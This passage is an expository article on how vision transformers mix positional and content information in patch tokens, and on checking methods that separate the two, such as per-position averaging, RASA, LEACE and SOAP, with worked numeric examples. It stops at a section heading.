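# Separating position from content in vision transformer representations, and checking the separation

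## What position and content mean in a vision transformer

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them together, as a language model processes the words of a sentence. It represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a patch token, that it carries from layer to layer. The token mixes what the patch shows (fur, brick, sky) with where the patch lies in the image, and many people who study or use these models want to separate the two. They can subtract the positional part, project it away, or change the model so that positional information never enters it. They usually check the result by training a simple classifier to predict each patch's position from what remains. If the classifier fails, authors tend to call position and content separated, but "separated" can refer to at least four different claims, and evidence for one is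 often not evidence for another.

### One image through the model

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard example, the base-sized model ViT-B/16. The model takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix turns these into the first version of the patch token, which is also 768 numbers long (the two lengths happen to agree at this model size). The model also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch, and uses its final state to classify the whole image.

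The tokens then pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and a small two-layer network (the MLP), which works on every token separately. Writing z for the tokens and LN for layer normalisation, one layer computes

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z)), and then z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′)).

Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the 768 numbers of a token to mean zero and variance one, then applies a learned scale and offset. It acts only on the copy that goes into attention or the MLP. The token itself is the sum of its starting vector and the output of every step so far, so a vector that enters at the start stays in the sum unless a later step adds its opposite. Its effect on attention and the MLP still varies, because layer normalisation divides by the spread of the whole token, and the same positional vector is scaled down more in a token with a large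 content part.

In the attention step, each of 12 parallel heads computes three 64-number vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The score between token i and token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √64. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and token i receives the weighted sum of all the values.

### How position gets in

This procedure does not depend on the order of the patches, because each score depends only on two vectors and a sum is the same in any order. Given a photograph with its 196 patches shuffled, a model without positional encoding produces exactly the same patch tokens as for the original, in shuffled order, and the same class token. It must therefore give both versions the same label, however it is trained. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained such a model, which treats its input as a "bag of patches". With five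 labelled examples per class, it reached 61.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against 64.2% for the model with positional encoding. The patches alone evidently carry most of the information needed to label a photograph.

Absolute encoding uses one vector for each grid position and adds it to the patch token there once, before the first layer. After this addition, position is part of the token, and later layers may copy, move or cancel it. In ViT-B/16 the vectors are learned, and after training, nearby positions have similar vectors, as do positions in the same row or column.

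Rotary encoding adds nothing to the token. It rotates the queries and keys inside every attention layer, by angles that depend on where the patch lies. Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, set out how this method, which comes from language models, carries over to images. The 64 numbers of a query pair up into 32 planes. In the simpler, axial version, 16 planes turn in proportion to the patch's row and 16 in proportion to its column. If one treats the two numbers in a plane as a single complex number, a query q in row n becomes q·e^(inθ), a key k in row m becomes k·e^(imθ), and the plane contributes

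Re[ q · k* · e^(i(n−m)θ) ]

to the score, where k* is the complex conjugate of k. The row numbers have dropped out and only their difference is left. With θ at one radian, a query in row 3 and a key in row 5 end up two radians apart, and so do a query in row 10 and a key in row 12. Other planes turn more slowly, down to about 0.013 radians per row, so that between them the planes cover short and long distances. Heo and colleagues also propose a mixed version in which each plane turns with both coordinates, at learned rates, because purely axial rotations handle diagonal directions badly.

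A rotary model does not rotate the values, so position affects a token only by changing which other tokens it draws on. This happens in every layer, so if position is removed from the representations partway through the model, the later layers will still apply it.

### Why people want the two apart

One reason to separate position from content is to understand attention. The attention score between two tokens is linear in each of them, so if every token is a positional part plus a content part, the score splits into a position–position term, a content–content term and two mixed terms. A high score between the tokens for a dog's two ears could come from any of these terms. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses such a split to study what information tokens exchange through attention. It reports that terms involving content dominate, both in a supervised ViT-B/16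 and in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. If the split leaves some positional information in the content part, the analysis counts it as content.

A more practical reason to separate position from content is to match or cluster patches by meaning. *INSID3* (2026) compares a marked point in one image with all the patches of another, using DINOv3, which succeeded DINOv2 and has a rotary position encoding. The similarities follow the image coordinates, so patches match partly because they lie in the same place. Removing the positional component substantially improved DINOv3's results on a benchmark of corresponding points, while the gain for DINOv2 was at most 0.3 percentage points. *DINO-KNN* (2026), which labels patches by their nearest neighbours in example images, applies the same correction before searching. Position can also be among the largest sources of variation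 in the tokens. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) found that the top two principal components encode left versus right and top versus bottom, and that suppressing such components improved both segmentation and nearest-neighbour classification.

Separating position from content matters most clearly for images with no preferred direction. A micrograph of a metal cross-section has no sky or central subject, and a grain in one corner is the same kind of object as a grain in another. *AutoRASOR* (2026), a paper on automated electron microscopy, found that even after averaging DINOv3 similarities over 45 micrographs, patches near the edge resembled an edge patch, more strongly in later layers. If a user labels a few areas on one side of such an image and trains a classifier on them, the classifier can learn to recognize the side instead of the material.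 *Maybe you don't need a U-Net* (2025) shows a poor segmentation of this kind, where hand-designed filters without a positional gradient worked well with the same uneven labels. Satellite images are similar because the camera's position does not depend on what lies below, as *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) points out.

### Reading position with a linear probe

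The standard way to find position is with a linear probe. For a token x, the probe computes Wx + b, which gives one score for each grid position, and predicts the position with the highest score. The experimenter fits W and b on some tokens, measures accuracy on others, and compares it with the accuracy of random guessing. This chance level is 1/196, or about 0.5%, for a 14 by 14 grid, and 1/256, or about 0.4%, for the 16 by 16 grid of a model with 14-pixel patches. For a probe that predicts only the row in a 14 by 14 grid, it is 1/14, or about 7.1%. Some researchers instead fit a regression to the coordinates and report R², the share of variance that the prediction explains, which has a baseline of zero.

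By this measure, ordinary patch tokens contain a lot of position information. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) decoded the exact grid position from early tokens of a supervised ViT-B/16 with 99.7% accuracy. In the decomposition study, accuracy fell to roughly 20% in the deepest layers, which is still about forty times chance. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) predicted position from DINOv2 tokens by regression, with R² values of 0.8 or above. They used micrographs because in ordinary photographs a probe can infer position by recognising sky.

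Pawlowsky and colleagues also found position information in DINOv3, where it grows with depth, even though the model's rotary encoding supplies only the offsets between patches, not their absolute coordinates. A rotary encoding therefore does not guarantee position-free tokens. Mannes and colleagues trace the coordinates to the border of the image. In four rotary models, row and column probes on the tokens entering the fifth layer were right 95–100% of the time for patches at the edge, but only 14–56% of the time for patches in the interior. A patch with no neighbours on its left must be in the first column, and attention can presumably detect this and pass the information inwards.

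### Four claims behind the word "separated"

Probe accuracy well above chance shows that the representation contains position information. Accuracy at chance is harder to interpret, because the conclusion it supports depends on which of the following claims is being made about the cleaned representation (the output of the method used to remove position). The statistical claims hold for a particular population of images and may fail for another.

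The claim of equal averages is that the cleaned token, averaged over many images, is the same vector at every grid position. The claim covers only the means, and a method can make it true directly by subtracting the differences between them.

Linear guardedness holds when no linear predictor of position has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error. The definition comes from *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing a chosen property from a representation. The definition concerns loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that some linear scores can still rank examples better than chance when it holds.

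Statistical independence is a much stronger condition than equal means. It requires the cleaned token to have the same distribution at every position, including its spread and shape. Every predictor of position, linear or nonlinear, fails only when this condition holds. For example, suppose a token is a single number that is always 0 in the left half of the image and is −1 or +1, equally often, in the right half. The mean is 0 in both halves, and a linear probe that minimises its loss predicts the side no better than a constant does. But the square of the number is always 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so it identifies the side exactly.

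The causal claim is that the model no longer uses position. Probing cannot establish this, because the claim concerns the network's behaviour. Removing position from a copy of the tokens for analysis leaves the network unchanged, so testing the claim requires running the model on the altered tokens, or with an altered encoding, and examining the output. Mannes and colleagues show that position can be easy to recover from the tokens even when the model performs poorly without one of its encodings. When they switched off the rotations in a model with both encodings, probe accuracy for exact position rose from 85.1% to 88.6%, while classification accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%. The position that the probe could recover did not replace what the rotations had supplied. *LEACE* reports a similar mismatch in a language model, where erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage in layer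 11, although linear probes recovered it best in earlier layers.

The claims are related as follows:

- Equal averages and linear guardedness imply each other, as *LEACE* proves, because a linear predictor's expected loss at a position cannot be lower than its loss on the average token there.
- Statistical independence implies equal averages and linear guardedness, but neither of them implies statistical independence.
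- Statistical independence implies the causal claim only if the model actually runs on the cleaned tokens, if independence holds for all the tokens of an image jointly, and if no later layer supplies position again.
- The causal claim implies none of the statistical ones, since position can sit in a token, perfectly readable, without any effect on the output.

The third implication holds only under conditions that are easy to overlook. Neighbouring patches tend to look alike, so a set of tokens can carry information about layout even when no single token does. A model with rotary position embeddings also reintroduces position at every layer. Linear guardedness gives even less assurance that the model does not use position, because transformer layers are nonlinear and may respond to patterns that no linear probe can exploit.

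### Leakage in both directions

Separating position from content produces a positional part and a content part, and either can contain information that belongs in the other. In the most common method, the positional part is the positional factor, which is the average patch token at one grid position minus the average over all positions. The content part is the content residual, which is the token minus both the overall average and the positional factor. The content residual can still contain position information, as in the example of the number that is 0 on one side and ±1 on the other. Authors usually look for this kind of leakage. The decomposition study trained linear probes on its content residuals, found chance-level accuracy in every layer, and concluded that the two factors were separated "without information leakage". That result can at most support the claim that position can't be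 decoded linearly from the residuals.

Content can also end up in the positional factor. If the top rows of most photographs show sky, the average token there partly encodes sky, and subtracting it removes some sky content from every top-row patch, including those that show a brick wall. A patch of the same wall lower in the image has different content subtracted. A position probe on the content residual does not detect this, because the residual's average is the same at every position whether the factor held position, content or both.

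## Subtracting the average vector at each position

The most direct way to remove position from patch tokens is to work out what the tokens at each grid position have in common and subtract it. Over thousands of images, the content at any one spot varies a great deal and should roughly average out, so whatever survives the averaging presumably comes from the position. The method needs no training and leaves the model as it is. For one layer of a ViT-B/16, the steps are:

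1. Run the model on many images and store the patch tokens of that layer. The class token has no grid position, so it stays out. With 5,000 images, this gives 980,000 tokens.
2. Average all the tokens to get the overall mean, a single vector of 768 numbers.
3. Average the tokens at each grid position over the images, which gives 196 vectors.
4. Subtract the overall mean from each of these 196 vectors. The results are the positional factors.
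5. Subtract from every token the overall mean and the positional factor for its position. What remains is the content residual.

If x(n, p) is the token for image n at position p, the method writes it as

x(n, p) = m + a(p) + r(n, p),

where m is the overall mean, a(p) the positional factor and r(n, p) the content residual. The equation is exact for every token, because the residual is by definition whatever the other two terms leave over. The positional factor does not depend on the image, so a user can compute it once and subtract it from the tokens of new images, provided that these have the same grid.

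Suppose a model has only two positions and each token is a single number. At the left patch, the number is 5 in half of the images and 7 in the other half. At the right patch, it is −1 in half and 5 in the other half. The left patch averages 6, the right patch averages 2, and the overall mean is 4. Subtracting the overall mean from each patch's average gives positional factors of +2 and −2.

| Position | Token | Overall mean | Positional factor | Content residual |
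|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 4 | +2 | −1 |
| Left | 7 | 4 | +2 | +1 |
| Right | −1 | 4 | −2 | −3 |
| Right | 5 | 4 | −2 | +3 |

The number 5 occurs on both sides, and the subtraction turns it into −1 on the left and +3 on the right. This is correct if the model adds 2 to everything on the left and takes 2 away from everything on the right, because the two fives then stood for different content. If they stood for the same content, the subtraction has created a false difference. We can't determine which case holds from the four numbers alone, because the arithmetic is the same in both.

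### Why the parts are uncorrelated

The residuals at any one position average to zero over the images, because step 5 subtracts exactly their average. The positional factor at that position is a constant. The average product of the two is therefore

average over n of [ a(p) · r(n, p) ] = a(p) · [ average over n of r(n, p) ] = a(p) · 0 = 0.

By the same argument, no coordinate of the positional factor correlates with any coordinate of the residual. In the example, the products on the left, 2 × (−1) and 2 × 1, sum to zero, and so do those on the right, (−2) × (−3) and (−2) × 3.

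The variance of the positional factors and the variance of the residuals sum to the total variance. In the example, the four tokens have a variance of 9 around their overall mean, with 4 from the positional factors and 5 from the residuals. Differences between the position averages therefore make up 44% of the variation. The same calculation on real tokens gives the positional share at each layer.

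Authors often call parts like these "orthogonal", but the word describes an average over images. The two parts can still occupy the same directions of the vector space, as they do in the example, which has only one direction. The zero correlation would also appear in the tokens of an untrained model, or if someone shuffled the position labels before averaging, so it is not a discovery about the network.

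### From analysis of variance to images

The method is a form of analysis of variance (ANOVA), a standard statistical technique for measurements that depend on several factors. ANOVA splits each measurement into an overall mean, a main effect for each factor, and interactions, which describe how one factor's effect changes with the level of another. Neuroscientists apply the same averaging to recordings from brain cells. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* splits a neuron's firing rate into effects of time, stimulus and decision, an interaction for every combination of these, and noise. The experimenters can estimate the interactions because they choose the stimuli and repeat each condition many times.

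Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, applied the idea to language models. Their version has four parts: the overall mean, a positional term, a context term and a residual. The context term is the average over all the tokens of one text minus the overall mean, so it captures what those tokens share, such as the text's topic. Suppose that in the example above one image has 5 on the left and −1 on the right, and another has 7 and 5. The images average 2 and 6, so their context terms are −2 and +2, leaving residuals of +1 or −1.

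Song and Zhong applied this to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2. In most layers, the positional terms formed a smooth curve in a space of roughly ten dimensions, and the context terms clustered by document. The size of the positional part differed a lot between models. Measured relative to the token vectors with their mean removed, on a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.84 for GPT-2 on web text, about 0.3 for BLOOM and between 0.07 and 0.21 for Llama 2. These differences are consistent with how the models encode position, since GPT-2 adds a position vector at the input whereas BLOOM and Llama 2 bring position in through attention. But the four models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

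They also found that individual positional vectors and individual context vectors are nearly at right angles. The averaging does not guarantee this, so it is a finding about the models. The cosine similarities are around 0.04 to 0.05 for GPT-2 and BERT, below a random baseline of about 0.1, but about 0.15 for BLOOM and 0.19 to 0.32 for Llama 2.

Another of their tests helps check whether the average at a position captures position. They fed BLOOM sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which have no topic or grammar, and recovered a positional curve of much the same shape, so the curve did not come from what texts typically contain at each position.

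In January 2026, Fenil Doshi, Thomas Fel, Talia Konkle and George Alvarez adapted the method to images in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*. They dropped the context term and kept the three parts defined earlier in this section, which they call the layer effect, the positional effect and the content residual. Their content residual corresponds to the sum of Song and Zhong's context term and residual, so it contains what all the patches in an image share, such as lighting or type of scene, as well as what each patch shows. They mention finer splits, by image or by class of object, as future work.

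### Splitting attention between content and position

Doshi and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet validation images through a supervised ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-B/14, which have the same depth and width. The DINOv2 model has four extra "register" tokens that belong to no patch. They computed the decomposition for all 12 layers of both models and checked it with a linear probe, whose accuracy fell to chance on the residuals. They then used the parts to study attention.

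For this they built on Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, who asked whether tokens attend mostly to tokens like themselves. If x is the token that sends the query and y the token that supplies the key, the attention score before scaling is xᵀWy, where W is the product of the head's query matrix and the transpose of its key matrix. A singular value decomposition rewrites W as a sum of simple pieces, so that

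score = Σᵢ σᵢ (x · uᵢ)(y · vᵢ).

Each piece, or mode, has a query direction uᵢ, a key direction vᵢ and a strength σᵢ. Each head in these models has 64 modes. A mode contributes to the score when x points along uᵢ and y points along vᵢ. It makes tokens attend to similar tokens when uᵢ and vᵢ are similar, and to tokens that differ from them when uᵢ and vᵢ are perpendicular or opposed.

Doshi and colleagues replace x and y with the three-part sum. Each mode's contribution then splits into nine products, such as content in the query with position in the key, and merging the mirror-image pairs leaves six. They measure the "energy" of a product by its square. In both models, content–content products had the most energy, followed by content–position products. Together these two made up most of the energy, especially in the deeper layers. Content–position products had a larger share in DINOv2 than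 in the supervised model in every layer. The paper plots these shares but does not give percentages.

Squaring makes the result depend heavily on the lengths of the parts. If residuals were twice as long as positional factors, and both lined up equally well with the modes, content–content energy would be 16 times position–position energy. Content may therefore dominate as much because residuals are long as because the query and key matrices weight it more strongly. Some of the energy also has no effect on attention. When the key side of a product is the overall mean, the product adds the same amount to a query's score with every key, and the softmax cancels it.

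Anyone repeating the analysis will have to decide which tokens to decompose and how to scale the energies. The query and key matrices receive tokens after layer normalisation, so the split of the score is exact only if one decomposes the normalised tokens. According to the paper's appendix, the energies of all the modes in a head are scaled to add up to one for each type of product separately. This gives every type the same total, so the comparison between types must use either the unscaled energies or a different scaling, and the formulas do not specify which.

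The scaling also affects the paper's finding that attention is specialised. Doshi and colleagues plotted all 9,216 modes of each model (12 layers, 12 heads, 64 modes) in a triangle whose corners stand for the layer effect, position and content. Most modes lay near a corner, somewhat more tightly in DINOv2, and whole heads separated similarly. If the plot uses the scaled energies, as the appendix describes, a mode near the position corner has a larger share of its head's positional energy than of the head's content energy, but not necessarily more positional energy than content energy in absolute terms.

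### The shape of the positional factor

The positional factors form a map of the image grid inside the model's vector space. Doshi and colleagues used principal component analysis to plot the 196 or 256 vectors of each layer along the three directions in which they vary most. In DINOv2, the points formed a nearly flat sheet in every layer, with neighbouring patches still next to each other. In the supervised model, the sheet collapsed, and by layer 5 the points lay almost on a line.

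A plot of the top three components shows only the largest features of the shape. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) also averages the tokens at each position, in DINO models, but counts how many dimensions the averages occupy. They occupy many dimensions in early layers, enough to identify precise locations, and about two in the final layers. The averages could still form a sheet in every layer, because a sheet that bends through many dimensions can look flat in a plot of the top three. Likewise, the near-line in the supervised model shows only where most of the variation between positions lies. Smaller components may preserve the second coordinate, and position remains partly decodable in that model's deepest layers.

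*Into the Rabbit Hull* also extracts the positional vectors by training a linear classifier to predict position and taking its weights. The two methods gave very similar results, so the shape is unlikely to be a quirk of averaging. However, both methods pick up average differences between positions, whatever causes them.

*Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence for a part that depends only on position. They gave DINOv2 an empty input, so it had only the position vectors to work with, and the output showed much the same grid-like pattern as the tokens of real photographs. Pawlowsky and colleagues add that the positional bias in a model's output is often a simple ramp, in which a feature rises steadily from one side of the image to the other, and that the same features do this in different images. A positional factor shared by all images can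 remove this kind of pattern well.

### What the additive form cannot express

The decomposition treats position as shifting every token at a given place by the same vector, whatever the patch shows. A network can also code the same content differently at different places, which a shared shift cannot describe. Suppose the first image in the example shows dark fur at both patches and the second shows bright fur at both. Going from dark to bright raises the token by 2 on the left, from 5 to 7, and by 6 on the right, from −1 to 5. In a purely additive model, the two changes would be equal. The closest additive model uses a change of 4 on both sides and misses each of the four numbers by 1.

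These misses are the interaction between content and position, and the method leaves them in the content residual. Dark fur has a residual of −1 on the left and −3 on the right, even though the content is the same. When patches are compared by their residuals, dark fur on the left is at a distance of 2 from both dark fur on the right and bright fur on the left. If the change on the right were larger than 6, bright fur on the left would be the closer match.

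Vision transformers should have interactions of this sort. Layer normalisation already makes the weight of a positional vector depend on the content it is mixed with. A patch at the border also has neighbours on fewer sides than an identical patch in the centre, so attention gives it a different mixture of surroundings. Song and Zhong acknowledge the problem for language models, where they found that their residual was "not negligible" and left higher-order interactions to future work.

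Yang and colleagues include the interaction explicitly. They write the model's output as

f(x) + g(position) + h(x, position),

where f is the content, g a pattern that depends only on position, and h the part that depends on both. To estimate these terms, they take a single image and make many random crops of it, some resized or flipped, so that one spot in the image lands at many grid positions. A small network learns f as a function of the place in the original image, while g is a function of the grid position and is the same for all crops. Halfway through training they fix g and bring in a third network for h, with a penalty that keeps h small.

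Their design can distinguish content from position because the same content appears at several positions across crops. Averaging over unrelated photographs lacks this comparison, however many photographs are used. However, cropping changes a patch's surroundings as well as its position, and the penalty on h can push some of the interaction into f.

### Which findings depend on the label "content"

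Calling the residual "content" thus assumes that interactions with position are small. Without that assumption, the residual is just the part of a token that varies between images at a fixed position. This part can still depend on position, as the residuals for dark fur do. Doshi and colleagues argue that attention reflects genuine semantic computation because the residual varies across images and accounts for most of the energy. Their measurements support a narrower claim, that attention scores depend mainly on what differs between images.

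The comparison between the two models may be misleading for the same reason. Any interaction between content and position left in the residuals counts towards content–content energy, although it is partly positional. If the supervised model encodes more of its positional information in interactions than DINOv2 does, DINOv2 will appear to mix content and position more even if it does not. Sorting modes and heads into content and position specialists also relies on labelling the residuals as content.

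The paper's most ambitious conclusion is that DINOv2 keeps a stable map of the image while steadily enriching the meaning of each patch, and that this combination underlies its better recognition of whole shapes. For every pair of layers, Doshi and colleagues correlated the full tokens of an image and, separately, its residuals. In DINOv2, the residuals of early and late layers were much less alike than the full tokens. In the supervised model, the two sets of correlations looked much the same, and early and late residuals stayed similar.

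The correlations indicate that a stable positional part makes DINOv2's layers look more alike. The evidence that changing residuals reflect richer meaning is weaker, since residuals also change when the model only alters how it encodes the same content at different positions. The link to shape recognition rests on two models that differ in training data and patch size as well as training method, and the study did not test whether altering the positional part or the residuals harms shape recognition.

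Other findings do not depend on the label. Doshi and colleagues report that DINOv2's query–key matrices spread their strength over more modes, and that query and key directions grow less alike with depth in both models. They calculated both results from the weights, without decomposing any tokens. The sheet and the near-line come from the positional factors alone, so interactions in the residual do not affect them either. They do depend on the assumption that the average at each position reflects the position itself and not what photographers tend to place there.

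## Projecting out the directions that carry position

To subtract an average, one has to know where each patch lies. A projection does without this information. It multiplies every token by the same matrix, wherever the patch lies, and so deletes the token's component along certain directions. If u is a vector of length one, the projected token is

x − (x · u) u.

For example, projecting out u = (1, 0) turns the token (3, 4) into (0, 4). This also removes any content that the model stores along u, so the amount of content lost depends on which directions are chosen. RASA takes the directions from the weights of a trained position probe. LEACE calculates them from the covariance between tokens and positions. SOAP picks principal components that respond the same way to photographs and noise, and weakens them without fully removing them.

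### Deleting what a position probe reads

RASA stands for "removal of absolute spatial attributes". Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025), in *Franca*, apply it to their open-source vision transformer, which they train in much the same way as DINOv2. The procedure works on the final patch tokens and leaves the rest of the model frozen:

1. Train a linear head with two weight vectors, one for the patch's row and one for its column. A sigmoid squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1, and training minimises the squared error against the true coordinates, scaled to the same range.
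2. Turn the two weight vectors into perpendicular vectors of length one, u_r and u_c.
3. Multiply every token by I − (u_r u_rᵀ + u_c u_cᵀ), which deletes its components along both.
4. Train a new head on the result and repeat until the error levels off, typically within nine rounds. The authors used eight for their own models.

RASA multiplies the matrices from all the rounds into a single matrix and merges it into the last layer, so the finished model needs no extra computation. The paper prints the matrix in step 3 without the brackets, as I − u_r u_rᵀ + u_c u_cᵀ, which would delete the row component but double the column component. The paper's separate equations for the projection and the subtraction have the correct signs.

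RASA needs several rounds because the direction a probe uses to read position usually differs from the direction in which position shifts the tokens. Suppose a token consists of two numbers, the first equal to position plus brightness and the second to brightness alone. Position is −1 on the left and +1 on the right, and brightness is −1 for dark patches and +1 for bright ones.

| Patch | Token | Probe direction deleted | Average difference deleted | LEACE |
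|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, dark | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Left, bright | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Right, dark | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Right, bright | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

A linear probe can predict the side exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1). Deleting that direction gives the third column of the table. The left patches now average −0.5 and the right patches +0.5, so a new probe can still predict the side better than chance. A second round would delete the only remaining direction, and brightness with it. The probe put weight on the second number only to cancel out brightness, but RASA treats the whole weight vector as positional.

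With 768 dimensions the loss is much smaller, since eight rounds delete at most 16 of them. Training also needs little data. Venkataramanan and colleagues used the 17,125 images of Pascal VOC, a standard segmentation dataset, and found that about 10,000 images are enough. Later segmentation results were almost the same whether the training images showed whole scenes or single objects.

The RASA paper tests whether its method makes tokens less positional by sorting the patches of many photographs into 65,000 clusters of similar tokens. It then calculates the entropy of the patch locations in each cluster, which is zero if all the patches come from one spot and highest if they are spread evenly over the image. Many DINOv2 clusters had low entropy, with patches that came from the same places in different photographs. After RASA, the average entropy was higher. Clusters depend on distances between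 tokens, so this test measures something that a linear probe does not. However, a cluster of sky patches has low entropy because sky is usually near the top of a photograph, and a cluster with only a few patches can't have high entropy. The increase therefore supports the claim that position influences the clusters less after RASA, but it doesn't measure how much positional information is left.

### Deleting the covariance with position

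In the two-number example, the average token is (−1, 0) on the left and (1, 0) on the right. Deleting the direction that connects them, (1, 0), makes the averages equal in one step and keeps brightness in the second number. *LEACE* generalizes this by showing that a fixed linear map prevents linear prediction of a label exactly when it maps every column of the token-label covariance matrix to zero. If the label is the patch's grid position, each column is a scaled copy of one positional factor, so the map must delete every direction the positional factors span.

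Many maps meet this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the tokens least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − m),

where m is the overall mean token, W the whitening matrix (the inverse square root of the tokens' covariance matrix) and W⁺ the matrix that reverses it. With Σ for the covariance between tokens and labels, P = (WΣ)(WΣ)⁺ is the projection onto the columns of WΣ. The superscript + denotes the pseudoinverse, which also works when a matrix has no ordinary inverse. The formula does the following:

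1. Subtract the mean from the token.
2. Whiten the result, so that tokens vary equally in all directions and no two coordinates correlate.
3. Keep only the part that lies in the directions correlated with position.
4. Reverse the whitening.
5. Subtract what comes out from the original token.

The last two columns of the table show what whitening adds. The plain projection sets the first number to zero and loses the brightness stored there. LEACE uses the correlation between the two numbers to calculate how much of the first is brightness, and removes only the rest. The mean squared change is 2 for the plain projection and 1 for LEACE. LEACE can isolate position perfectly here because the two numbers determine it exactly. The numbers in a real token usually don't determine position exactly, so LEACE also removes some content that resembles position.

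*LEACE* reports an experiment on seven language models that suggests this matters in practice. The experiment erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal, an orthogonal projection that deletes the same covariance columns. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69. LEACE raised the loss less in all seven models, but part of the gap may come from its correction for the mean, which the orthogonal method lacks. LEACE's advantage could be larger or smaller for position in images.

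### How many dimensions to give up

The choice of label determines how many dimensions LEACE deletes. With one label for each of 196 grid positions, the covariance matrix has 196 columns. The positional factors add up to zero, so at most 195 of these columns are independent, and LEACE can delete up to 195 of 768 dimensions, about a quarter. This is still a small number compared with repeated probe removal. *LEACE* tested both methods on 18 parts of speech in BERT, and LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly deletes a classifier's weight directions much as RASA does, had deleted 360 after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

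Given the row and column numbers as two numerical labels, LEACE deletes two dimensions, after which no least-squares regression can predict either coordinate from the tokens. This does in one step roughly what RASA approaches over eight rounds.

However, removing the directions that predict coordinates can leave some position information behind. Suppose a component is high in the middle rows of the image and low near the top and bottom. Its covariance with the row number is zero because the top and bottom halves cancel out. It therefore doesn't help a head predict coordinates, and further rounds of RASA don't change this, since every new head has the same two targets. But a probe with a separate score for each of the 196 positions can use the component to tell the middle from the edge. So even if a paper shows that coordinates have become unpredictable, such a probe might still perform above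 chance.

This matters less in the final layers of DINO models, where one would apply RASA, because the position averages there occupy only about two dimensions, as the previous section described. In early layers they occupy many. For the cases in between, one can add labels step by step. Five labels (the row, the column, their squares and their product) cover simple curves. Treating each row and each column as a class removes at most 26 dimensions and prevents any linear prediction of the row or the column alone, though some combinations of the two may stay readable.

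Sampling noise increases the number of directions that appear to carry position. Averages over a finite number of images differ slightly between positions even if the true averages don't, so the estimated covariance will almost always span the full 195 directions. Projecting out only the strongest directions removes fewer dimensions but leaves small differences between the averages.

### Damping components that ignore the image

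*Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* presents SOAP (Semantically Orthogonal Artifact Projection), a method that uses no position labels. It is based on the idea that positional signals should persist even in images that show nothing. The method computes the principal components of a model's patch tokens on ImageNet, then runs the model on 50,000 photographs and 50,000 synthetic images.

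Each synthetic image is a random mixture of noise with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as a photograph, white noise whose contrast varies smoothly across the image, and a smooth gradient. Plain noise, single colours and simple gradients gave similar responses, but the mixture was preferred because its statistics are closer to those of real photographs.

For every component and grid position, let P be the share of photographs in which the token's value along the component is zero or positive, and Q the same share for the synthetic images. The score at that position is

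2 [PQ + (1 − P)(1 − Q)] / [√(P² + (1 − P)²) + √(Q² + (1 − Q)²)],

and the component's score is the average over all positions. If the value is positive in every image of both kinds, the score is 1. If it is positive in every photograph and in no synthetic image, the score is 0. A component whose sign is a coin toss in both kinds scores 0.71, which is not far below the threshold of 0.75 that the authors use. Where P and Q are equal at every position, 0.75 corresponds to the same sign in about 68% of images.

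SOAP multiplies each component by 1 − w, where w is roughly the component's score if it is above the threshold and roughly zero otherwise. A component above the threshold with a score of 0.9 therefore shrinks to about a tenth of its size. The threshold applies to a component's rank, and a component exactly on it gets half weight, so anyone reimplementing SOAP should check whether the ranks start at 0 or 1.

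The paper scores eight models. Six of them (DINOv2, DINOv3, iBOT, MAE, CAPI and I-JEPA) were trained with masked image modelling, a task in which the model predicts hidden patches. Each of these six had at least two components above 0.75, and the top two were the left–right and top–bottom components described in the first section. DINO, which learned from comparing views of whole images, and DeiT3, which learned from labels, had none above 0.75. The paper concludes that masked image modelling causes the positional bias. The pattern is clear, but the comparison group has only two models, and the eight also differ in size and training data.

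A model's tokens can also carry position when the score is low, because the score covers one component at a time and position can sit in combinations of weaker components. Conversely, a component that was positive for every token of every image would score 1 without varying by position. The score measures how little a component depends on content, and only the maps of the top components show that they are positional.

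Synthetic images do have an advantage over photographs for estimating the positional component. Some components respond strongly in the centre of photographs but not in the centre of noise images. The authors attribute this to photographers tending to place objects in the middle. SOAP can keep such components, whereas averaging over photographs at each position would class them as positional.

### Damping is not erasure

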